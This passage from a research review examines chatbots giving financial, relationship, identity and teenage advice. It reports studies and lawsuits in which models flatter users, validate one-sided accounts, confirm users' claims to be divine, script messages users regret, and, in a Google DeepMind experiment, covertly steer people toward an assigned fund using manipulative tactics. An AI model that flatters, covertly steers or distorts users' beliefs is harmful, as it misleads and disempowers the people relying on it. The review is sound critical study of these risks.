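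The benchmark counts every change of answer as noise, which exaggerates the models' overreaction if some changes were genuine. If the answers were much more reliable than they appear in the survey (ρ = 0.8), Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly match the benchmark, but the other six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%. Bakshi and colleagues do not argue that the models give worse advice than human advisers, although they cite research in which a language model responded about three times as strongly as human advisers did to stated risk tolerance.

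They give mood as one reason people answer differently on different days, but neither audit measured it. If excitement raised Carla's answer by one level on the American scale, these models would typically recommend putting another 20 to 29 percentage points of her £6,000 into shares, or about £1,200 to £1,700. The audits don't show whether excitement raises people's answers by that much. They measured recommendations rather than losses, so they can't help settle allegations such as Hannah Madden's, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that ChatGPT's encouragement led her into debt.

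### One question before the advice

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways of making the advice more stable. The first was to add a sentence telling the models that people often answer the risk question differently when asked again. This reduced the swings, but it also moved everyone's recommendations towards a middling portfolio. For people who wanted no financial risk, the average recommended holding in shares rose from 4% to 22%, which ignored the wishes of anyone who really was that cautious.

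The researchers also gave the models each client's answers to three more questions, such as how likely the client would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund. The advice became more cautious and varied less between clients, but for six of the seven models it was not detectably steadier relative to the differences between clients.

Finally, they ran a scripted test in which the client's new answer was one level away from the previous one and the adviser asked about the difference. When the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed that the change was deliberate, the models responded at least as strongly as before. Unlike the warning, the question let the models distinguish a passing answer from a real change of mind. However, the scripted replies were unusually clear, and a real client might say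 "I don't know, I just feel good about it".

A chatbot might be less likely to question someone who seems upset. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models the same Reddit posts twice, once as an account of somebody's behaviour or opinions and once as a message from the user. When the post came from the user, the models dropped between 27.7% and 46.3% of the criticisms of behaviour they had made in the other version. Adding information about the user's recent mood made most models even more evasive, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it increased this kind of sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points on posts about personal conflicts.

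Loneliness and distress had the largest effects, which gives more reason to worry about someone who asks what to do with their savings after a divorce than about an excited user like Carla. However, the posts were about quarrels and opinions, and a model may give franker answers about a credit card that charges 24% interest. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested financial tasks and found that models made substantially more mistakes when they had information about the user's preferences. Accuracy fell less when users openly disputed a correct answer.

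### A cheerful adviser

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell good financial advice from a pleasant manner. Each participant played an investor with particular preferences, such as steady dividends or undervalued companies. An adviser running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, interviewed them about those preferences and then discussed four shares with them one at a time. Participants ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's.

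In one part of the study, 31 people tried advisers with two different personalities. The extroverted adviser was agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness. The conscientious adviser was reserved and more inclined to worry.

| Measure | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's ranking (from −1 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again (from 1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
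| Trust in its knowledge (from 1 to 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 |
| Feeling content to rely on it, all participants (from 1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Feeling content to rely on it, when both advisers had recorded most preferences correctly | 5.24 | 4.71 |

People were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, although their choices were further from the expert's after talking to it. The last comparison was the only one in which they felt significantly more content to rely on it. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report a significance test for the gap in the quality of choices, and with 31 participants it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, a likely reason is that the extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks.

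Trust in the adviser's knowledge hardly differed between the two personalities. Similarly, in a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people didn't find friendlier chatbots more helpful but still relied on them slightly more. A cheerful manner may bring people back without convincing them that the adviser is an expert. But the personalities differed in several ways at once, and an adviser told to be less conscientious might give worse advice however friendly it sounds.

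Another 29 people compared an adviser that used their recorded preferences with one that didn't. The personalised adviser brought their rankings of shares closer to the expert's, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the other adviser. But when it had recorded most of their preferences wrongly, the correlation fell to −0.23, so people tended to rank less suitable shares higher. They rated the two advisers about equally on nearly every question, including both kinds of trust.

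The advisers recorded the risk-taking investor's preferences least accurately, at 53%, compared with 89% for a human expert. Participants sometimes confused financial terms, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed. Because participants were role-playing with no money at stake, the study is better evidence of how people judge an adviser than of how much they would lose.

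### Covert steering

Both of those advisers were supposed to help, but in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind gave a chatbot a hidden goal. Their experiments with Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Of these, 3,309 did the finance task, and the others discussed public policy or health supplements.

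Participants in the finance task believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in Britain, between two invented funds. In the British and American version, the Global Market Fund held 500 large companies and might gain about 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The Future Innovation Fund held newer technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more. A bad year would cost about £20 if the whole £1,000 were in the first fund, and £250 or more if it were in the second.

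The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, they instructed Gemini to promote one of the funds using manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering condition, they gave it the same hidden goal without instructing it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or make up facts. The control group read cards with analysts' opinions instead of talking to a chatbot. These cards were also slanted, with three arguments for one fund and three against the other.

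Afterwards, participants divided the money again. They could then keep a small real bonus (£1 in Britain) or stake some of it on their chosen strategy for a chance to double it.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched most of their money to the promoted fund, having first preferred the other | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Moved much further into the promoted fund, having first preferred it or been neutral | 49% | 42% | 17% |
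| Staked some of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Asked to consult a professional adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |

Talking to the steered chatbot changed far more minds than reading the cards did. The effect on the bonus was smaller but still significant. The differences in requests for a professional adviser could be due to chance. Telling Gemini to manipulate people significantly changed only how many moved further into a fund they already preferred or had been neutral about.

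Some of the effect may come from conversation itself. Participants exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot and could ask it about anything they didn't follow, which they couldn't do with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this helped them engage with the technical details. A comparison with a neutral chatbot would have separated the effect of steering from the effect of being able to ask questions.

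Staking the bonus wasn't necessarily a mistake. Gemini promoted the safer fund to some people, and the bonus shrank only if the chosen strategy lost more than 5%. According to the figures shown to British and American participants, someone who put everything in the Global Market Fund would keep the whole bonus even in a typical bad year. The stake therefore measures people's confidence in their strategy and doesn't show that the chatbot cost them money.

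The experiment tested covert steering without varying how caring the chatbot sounded, and participants had no time to form a bond with it. The researchers measured how often Gemini used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, only in the policy task, because they had checked their automated judge only on policy conversations. The judge flagged such cues in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but those rates may not apply to conversations about money.

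The results are still a reason to worry about sponsored advice. Unlike the voters in the covert persuasion experiment, someone who asks a chatbot to compare two unfamiliar funds has already raised the subject and probably has few firm opinions about it, so a hidden bias toward one fund in the chatbot's answer could affect their choice much more.

### The case for asking a chatbot

Advice from a chatbot with no hidden goal may be better than what many people do on their own. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation took a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the reply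 into amounts to spend, save and invest.

Among the real respondents, more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, and a third held no shares. Almost everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice in the simulation had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, and nearly all held shares. They mostly used diversified funds rather than single companies or cryptocurrency, and reduced their shareholdings after about 45. Economists generally recommend all of this.

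GPT-5.2's replies also covered some of the questions that Carla's chatbot missed. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having money within easy reach, but 84% of the replies did, usually in advice to build an emergency fund. If Carla had asked GPT-5.2, its reply would probably have included advice to set some cash aside before buying shares.

When people mentioned financial hardship, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of their income and holding 1 point less in shares. Saving less makes sense for someone who can't cover this month's bills. The reduction in shares seems small for people who may need the money at short notice, though the calculation already allowed for their income and wealth. The researchers identified hardship from keywords, so the result shows how GPT-5.2 responded to what people wrote about their circumstances, not how it would respond to someone who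 sounded frightened.

GPT-5.2 gave poor advice about job loss. When simulated people became unemployed, their income fell by about half, and the model recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion even when they had enough savings to cut less. It also recommended fewer shares when the same request came from a woman rather than a man. When a more detailed request set out the person's finances and asked for professional planning, the recommended spending after a job loss was closer to what economists recommend.

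These effects assume that people follow the advice perfectly for a lifetime, which few would do. Choukhmane and colleagues also distinguish between following advice and merely receiving it. Their findings are compatible with those of Ross and Lo, because advice can be sound on average and still fit individuals badly. Someone with no savings would benefit from being told to build some, even by a chatbot that gives nearly everyone the same answer.

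Some evidence also comes from real choices. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants tasks that included portfolio allocation and stock-market forecasting, though no participant was deciding what to do with an inheritance. The moderating effect of their sycophantic chatbot didn't differ significantly between kinds of task. The chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models they checked.

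### Assistants with access to bank accounts

The requests that people wrote for Choukhmane and colleagues show that a chatbot usually gets little information about a user's finances. People described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount. One solution is to give the chatbot access to users' accounts. In May 2026, OpenAI began previewing a feature that lets US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan connect it to their bank, brokerage and credit card accounts through Plaid. Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT could read balances, transactions, investments and debts but could not move money.

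With this access, a chatbot would have Carla's card balance and her single month of savings without asking her. That could make its advice much more suitable if the model gives those facts enough weight. Ross and Lo gave models full profiles, and most still relied mainly on stated risk tolerance. Account data also leave out a lot, such as a loan from a brother or a rumour of redundancies at work.

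Access to personal information may also make the advice more persuasive. In the UK advice trial, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they had followed GPT-4o's advice when it had personal information about them. A recommendation that cites Carla's balance will probably seem well informed to her, whether or not the balance affected the recommendation.

### Gambling and spending on the companion itself

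Someone with a gambling problem may be very willing to take financial risks but barely able to absorb losses. Several research teams have used AI to identify such people from their betting records. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a plan for reviewing this work, describes two models that used online casino players' bets, deposits and frequency of play to predict which of them reported gambling problems. Given one player who reported problems and one who didn't, the better model would rank the first as the greater risk 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

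A chatbot usually has no betting records and relies on what the user discloses. Studies of how chatbots reply to someone who says they have gambled away their rent and want to win it back are hard to find. The principle of suitability suggests that the chatbot should treat this disclosure as a fact about the person's capacity for risk. If it has memory, that fact should limit its later advice, for example about cryptocurrency, even when the person sounds confident.

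Companion apps add a conflict of interest, because the user may be spending money on the companion itself. An app that sells subscriptions, extra features or virtual gifts earns more when a lonely user decides that the relationship is worth paying for. De Freitas and colleagues showed that emotional pressure at the end of a conversation keeps people talking, but they measured time and messages, not purchases. As with a share fund, whether a subscription is affordable depends on the buyer. Owen would hardly notice £15 a month, but Carla would in effect be borrowing it at 24%.

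## Decisions about relationships, lifestyle and identity

A year after Carla put her inheritance into a fund, she could calculate what the advice had cost her. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice can't do the same, because nobody knows how the relationship would have gone.

Suppose Maya has lived with Daniel for six years. He has started coming home late twice a week and keeping his phone face down. She describes this to a chatbot and asks if he is hiding something. He is hiding job interviews rather than an affair, because his firm plans to cut staff and he doesn't want to frighten her.

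### Advice about someone who isn't there

The chatbot has only Maya's account, which she wrote while upset. Asking it to imagine Daniel's side wouldn't supply his account. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on helping couples reflect on a conflict together, cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after getting that person's own view, but not after trying to imagine it. The experiments tested people rather than chatbots, but a chatbot guessing at Daniel's reasons has even less information than Maya, who has known him for years. Stepping back from one's feelings can be calming, but it doesn't supply the partner's account either.

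Often there is also no correct answer. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short questions about situations that the available evidence couldn't settle, such as a supervisor who had seemed cold in two meetings. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025, and only 9 of the 72 replies left the interpretation open. Their standard was strict, since a reply failed if it recommended an action that assumed one reading of events. One reply failed partly for suggesting a gentle conversation with a friend about an unpaid debt, which sounds like good advice. The better measure of overconfidence is probably the 29 replies (40%) that settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant.

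The models adopted the narrator's reading in 36% of replies to first-person questions and 19% of replies to third-person ones. In response to third-person questions, they more often replaced the narrator's reading with another that was just as confident. Most replies used words like "maybe" while still favouring one interpretation. One researcher coded all the replies, and the models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

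The person a user describes can also be harmed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, and that he sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Few one-sided accounts lead to anything like this, but the absent person has no chance to correct them.

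Even if Maya knew exactly where Daniel had been, she would still have to decide whether a secret kept out of fear is a betrayal. She might stay and another woman with the same facts might leave him, and neither would be mistaken, because that judgment has to come from each woman's own values.

### A false belief, a borrowed verdict and a scripted message

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

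The chatbot might tell Maya that late nights and a hidden phone are classic signs of an affair, and that she can be almost certain Daniel is having one. She would then believe something false about him, which Sharma and colleagues call *reality distortion*.

Maya then asks if she is overreacting. The chatbot replies that Daniel is manipulative, that she deserves better and that she must put herself first. Maya has always believed that couples should hear each other out, but she accepts what the chatbot says. This is an example of *value judgement distortion*, which could happen even if Daniel really were having an affair.

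Finally, Maya asks what to say to Daniel. The chatbot writes a four-sentence message ending the relationship and tells her to send it before he gets home. She pastes it in unchanged. If the message doesn't express what she cares about, this is *action distortion*. It could also happen without the other two distortions. Maya might know the truth and want to give Daniel another chance, but be so tired that she sends a harsher message than she means to.

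Leaving Daniel would not be disempowering in itself. If he were having an affair and Maya had judged it by her own standards, a chatbot that helped her decide what to say would have been useful, even if the evening was painful. The framework also does not treat every lost skill as a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They worry more about effects that compound. Once Maya has moved out, she will make later choices in circumstances that a false belief created, and she may never learn that the belief was false.

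They also identify four *amplifying factors*, which don't disempower anyone by themselves but may make it more likely:

- *Vulnerability* covers crises, isolation and major upheavals.
- *Attachment* might lead someone to put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests.
- *Reliance* means needing the AI to get through ordinary life. In severe cases, users asked whether to shower or eat first.
- *Authority projection* means treating the AI's judgement as superior to one's own. Most users who did this treated it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" or addressed it as a god.

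### The study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied this framework to 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to read the conversations, which protected users' privacy. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on the three distortions and four amplifying factors.

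A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so the ratings mostly measure a conversation's potential to lead to distortion. Anthropic published these rates in its summary of the study.

| What the model rated | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Potential for value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Potential for action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |
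| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 | 1 in 55 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 | about 1 in 500 |
| Reliance | 1 in 2,500 | about 1 in 500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 8,500 |

Action distortion is the rarest of the three distortions at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, probably because a severe rating requires someone to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. A single break-up message like Maya's would count as moderate at most.

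The rates are rough. In a test of 350 ratings, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe for reality distortion, about two-thirds of the severe ratings would be false alarms. In another test, the filter also missed some cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

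The potential for distortion varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, although the figure is nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, about 1% for business and finance, and close to zero for software development. The low rate for business and finance isn't evidence that personal advice about money is safe, because that category presumably includes a lot of routine office work.

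Reality distortion most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling, and Claude usually validated the user's suspicion rather than inventing something. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emojis and the timing of texts as proof of love. In another, it called a spouse's behaviour "textbook abuse" after hearing only the user's side. When users in the second group expressed mixed feelings or added context, Claude typically took it as a sign that they were minimising the abuse.

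Some of those spouses may well have been abusive, and the rating model couldn't check that either. Sharma and colleagues write that when someone is in acute danger, their safety should come before concerns about empowerment. A user who describes violence at home needs help getting to safety, and a balanced list of perspectives could do serious harm.

Claude's verdicts on colleagues and on everyday habits were each common enough to form a separate group. In the first group, Claude called users' managers "toxic" or "cowards", and some users resigned or cut off contact partly because of how it had described their workplace. Ruth's conversation would fit in this group. In the second, users asked Claude to judge their spending, drinking, gaming or dating, and it told them what they "should" and "must" do.

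All four amplifying factors were associated with greater potential for distortion, partly because the definitions overlap. For example, a user saying they trust the AI's judgement more than their own counts towards both authority projection and severe value judgement distortion. The association with vulnerability is less open to this objection, though people in distress probably also ask more personal questions.

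### Ratings, regret and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues examined another 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were positive, and the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The ratings can't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful reply.

User approval was below average in conversations with signs that someone had acted on Claude's words against their own values. It was above average when users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, presumably because they still believed it. User ratings would therefore be a particularly poor way to detect harm that users don't recognize.

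In the main sample, roughly 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs of actual action distortion and 720 (0.048%) showed signs of actual reality distortion. Most of the users with false beliefs expressed no regret, even after ending relationships or confronting people.

People who sent messages that Claude had written or coached often regretted them. In some conversations about dating, Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying, and users came back to ask what to say next. Those who regretted a message wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Several had upset a partner or relative, or found that the other person had blocked them.

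These cases are the study's most direct evidence of harm, but they are hard to interpret. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and someone may blame the script because the reply was unkind. Others may have sent a scripted message, been glad they did and never mentioned it. The figures could also be too low, because a person who regrets a message may not tell the chatbot.

Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the trend. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models but continued gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have complained less about simple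 failures as the models got better at ordinary tasks, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

### Why changed values are hard to find

In the main sample, the study found no direct evidence of actual value judgement distortion, where someone replaces their own values with the AI's. The method could easily have missed it, because it looked at one conversation at a time and relied on users to recognise the problem and say so before the conversation ended. Someone who has absorbed another person's standards may not notice for years, and Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship.

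If Maya adopted the view that self-protection comes before everything else, she would sincerely describe it as her own. Some users who asked about their habits adopted Claude's moral language and commitments as their own standards. They may have borrowed Claude's values, or Claude may have helped them express something they already believed, and a transcript can't show which.

The researchers also had no confirmed example of this form of harm on which to test their classifier. The low approval they reported in rated conversations flagged for it therefore deserves less confidence than their result about regretted messages.

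Anthropic supplied the conversations, the models that rated them and some of the researchers. It acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers, and it has piloted a scheme in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude. Interviewing users before and after a major decision would probably do more to settle the question of values than studying another set of transcripts.

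### Choosing to defer

Maya might object that she wanted someone to tell her what to do. People often leave decisions to doctors, priests and older sisters, and a person who is exhausted or inexperienced may reasonably trust another's judgement over their own. The users in the study mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. On this view, their high ratings mean they got what they wanted, and it is condescending to call them disempowered.

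Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They write that deference is not a problem in itself, that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, and that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They argue that deference disempowers people only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with their values. They add that it can create potential for harm, especially without informed consent or safeguards. A doctor, for example, has great power over a patient's treatment and understanding of their health, which is why medicine has ethical training and principles to protect the patient's autonomy.

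This supports the definition better than the measurements. The model that rated the conversations usually couldn't determine whether deferring had turned out well, so it counted repeated requests like "what should I do?" as a warning sign regardless of the outcome. In one of the researchers' invented test cases, a tired user who hasn't eaten by 1pm asks the AI to "just decide for me". Two sample replies both recommend food before work. The researchers class the one that gives orders as supporting disempowerment and the one that ends by asking what sounds more doable as avoiding it, although being told to eat a banana seems unlikely to threaten anyone's values.

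The researchers also found that their grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot could add that phrase to any verdict without making the verdict less influential.

The point about consent is stronger in Maya's case. She chose to take advice, but probably thought the chatbot was weighing evidence about Daniel. If she had realised it had only her suspicions to go on, and that chatbots are especially prone to agree with users about relationships, she might have waited until he came home.

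### Exploring an identity and having it confirmed

Some decisions about how to live depend on who a person thinks they are. Adults and teenagers, whose identities are still developing, ask chatbots whether they might be gay, whether they still believe in God, or whether autism would explain a lifetime of feeling out of place. A chatbot can help them explore the possibility by explaining what a label means, asking what prompted the question and keeping several answers open, without telling them that the label applies. People may come out to their parents, leave a church or change their medical care because of such a label, so confirming it prematurely can have lasting effects.

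No outside test can establish whether someone is gay, so the person's own judgement counts most, though reassurance can help them reach it. *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a participant whose friends all considered their orientation aberrant, for religious or other normative reasons. The participant asked chatbots "is it normal to be gay?" and was comforted by replies that there was nothing wrong with them. These replies were affirming but not sycophantic, because they rejected the friends' condemnation without telling the participant what their orientation was. Another participant's chatbot mainly echoed their thoughts and feelings, which helped them explore their identity without much direction.

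In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health, and gender or sexual health. Some LGBTQ+ respondents turned to a chatbot because they lacked other support, and some thought it might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. For someone who can't raise these subjects at home, talking privately with a patient chatbot may be much better than not talking about them at all.

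But LGBTQ+ respondents used chatbots less than the others. Averaged over 15 situations, they were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used one, with a 95% interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. The gap was clearest for relationship advice, at 10 points. Their reasons included worries about sycophancy and the effects on their own thinking. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people, but the survey shows that people who need support can still be critical of where they get it.

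Both studies report how people felt about chatbots, not how their lives went afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues recommend designing chatbots that help LGBTQ+ people find information through one another rather than replace those contacts. An online forum can introduce someone to people who have asked the same question and lived with different answers, whereas a chatbot can only describe such people.

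Religious and spiritual identity is harder to judge from outside. Someone thinking of leaving their parents' church might want to know how other people have managed it, or to work out which beliefs they still hold. A chatbot can help with either without deciding whether God exists. Sharma and colleagues object when an AI presents a tarot or astrology reading as literal prediction, especially if it overrides medical or financial evidence, but they don't object to using these practices as a prompt for reflection.

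In the most severe conversations, Claude answered users' claims to be a prophet or a divine being with "CONFIRMED" and "YOU ARE". Some of these users may have been experiencing delusions, which need medical attention. In milder cases, people repeatedly asked Claude to interpret dreams and signs, and many dismissed traditional sources of spiritual guidance, though some still prayed on their own or occasionally went to church. Anthropic had earlier found that sycophancy was most frequent in conversations about spirituality, which gives some reason for concern about these users too.

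### Self-diagnosis and the Chesterton lawsuit

Clinicians can assess a diagnosis against criteria, unlike a faith or an orientation. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat overconfident diagnosis as reality distortion. In their instructions to the rating model, the potential for distortion is mild if a user mentions disliking loud noises, preferring routines and struggling with eye contact, and the AI repeatedly calls these common autistic traits without adding that many other people have them. It is moderate if the AI tells a user several times that distraction and procrastination are "definitely core ADHD symptoms" and that the user could very well have ADHD.

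The missing caveat matters because a trait can be common among autistic people without being good evidence of autism. If, to use invented figures, 2% of adults were autistic and a set of traits occurred in 80% of autistic adults and 15% of everyone else, then 16 autistic people and 147 others in every 1,000 adults would have those traits. Only about one in ten people who recognised themselves in the description would be autistic. Someone whose therapist has already raised the possibility of autism is more likely to be autistic to begin with, which is a good reason to seek an assessment. A chatbot could help that person prepare by collecting examples from childhood and work, including ones that don't fit the description.

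Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old college employee from Pennsylvania, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in March 2026. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) summarises her complaint. Chesterton alleges that after her therapist suggested she might be on the autism spectrum, she asked ChatGPT about autism, and it flattered her and validated all her thoughts. She then asked it to analyse her job performance, relationships and childhood memories as she tried to decide for herself whether she was neurodivergent. She says she repeatedly told it to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, but it kept going back to them.

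*Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that she allegedly exchanged 1,600 chats with ChatGPT in nine days, some late at night. Her friends and family doubted her ideas about autism, which the complaint says ChatGPT had validated and refined. She allegedly had a psychotic break on a family holiday in July 2025 and has been on medical leave since. Redmond says she began asking about autism in the summer of 2025, but Blackburn says 2023.

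Microsoft declined to comment to Redmond, and OpenAI didn't respond, though it has disputed allegations in similar cases. The lawsuit doesn't depend on whether Chesterton is autistic, because a chatbot that suggests a correct diagnosis could still harm someone by encouraging her to reinterpret her whole life through it, day and night, with nobody else involved. The cause of her breakdown will be difficult to establish, because chatting at all hours could have been an early symptom of the illness as well as a contributor to it.

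## Children and teenagers

Suppose Isaac, who is 14, finds out that his friends have started a group chat without him. He plays in the school orchestra with them, so he asks a chatbot whether he should quit. It replies that he deserves friends who value him and that walking away takes courage.

Ruth got a similar answer about her job. There are good reasons to think this kind of answer could do Isaac more harm, but researchers have tested only some of those reasons with chatbots.

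### What differs by age

Much of the argument comes from general research on adolescence. Teenagers tend to be especially sensitive to approval and rejection, and they are still learning to manage emotions and control impulses. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as a reason to study young users of AI companions separately, but the research itself isn't about chatbots. If it also applies to chatbot use, Isaac will probably feel the rejection more sharply than an adult would and find it harder to wait until morning to email the conductor.

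Isaac's identity is also less settled. Namvarpour and colleagues draw on developmental research suggesting that teenagers work out who they are by exploring and by making stories out of their experiences. This makes borrowed values even harder to detect in teenagers than in adults. A researcher could ask whether Maya's decision to leave Daniel fitted what she had believed for years, but Isaac may not yet know how much he cares about music.

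Teenagers have had less time than adults to learn that a confident adviser can be wrong. How this affects their response to a chatbot's advice needs study, because the trials that measured whether people follow such advice, or become surer of themselves after a flattering reply, recruited adults. Berkane and colleagues cite limited direct evidence that middle-school pupils held misconceptions about chatbots, including the belief that chatbots are always correct.

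Research on whether younger people attribute more human qualities to chatbots has had mixed results. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites work on Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, in which some users under 15 described it as a friend much like their human friends. But in the paper's own study of 11-to-15-year-olds, age did not predict how human a chatbot seemed. Younger participants trusted a friendly chatbot slightly more, with age accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust. Because the study included no one older than 15, it could easily have missed a difference between 12-year-olds and adults.

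### How many young people ask for support

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The figure was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

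Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional. People who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of also using a chatbot, so chatbots don't simply replace professional care. The headline figure describes young adults better than children, because the odds of use were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14.

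Of those who had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, 43% did so at least monthly, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. Most (63%) had told nobody about it. About 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, though RAND warns that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people rather than the quality of the advice.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 conducted in the autumn of 2025, found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The share was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers.

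NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on two more American surveys, one by the advocacy group Common Sense Media and the other by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes an international Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people.

| Survey | Ages and place | What the researchers asked about | Result |
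|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 12 to 21, US | Ever using a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13 to 17, US | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| JED Foundation, in NPR | 9 to 17, US schools | Using a chatbot for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |
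| Common Sense Media, in NPR | 9 to 12, US | Ever using a chatbot or AI companion, for any purpose | Nearly half |
| Gallup, in Gault | 15 to 22, 16 countries | Asking AI for advice | 68% |
| Gallup, in Gault | 15 to 22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

The JED Foundation's figure is about five times Pew's, although their age groups overlap. The foundation's question combined companionship with four kinds of distress. It might count a student who asks ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether everything will be OK, even if the student doesn't think of that as "emotional support". Use may also have grown between the two surveys. Any single figure for how many children confide in AI depends mostly on the question asked.

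The JED Foundation found that young people who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The charity's researcher cautioned that distress may lead students to use chatbots. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest AI use and poor mental health may each contribute to the other.

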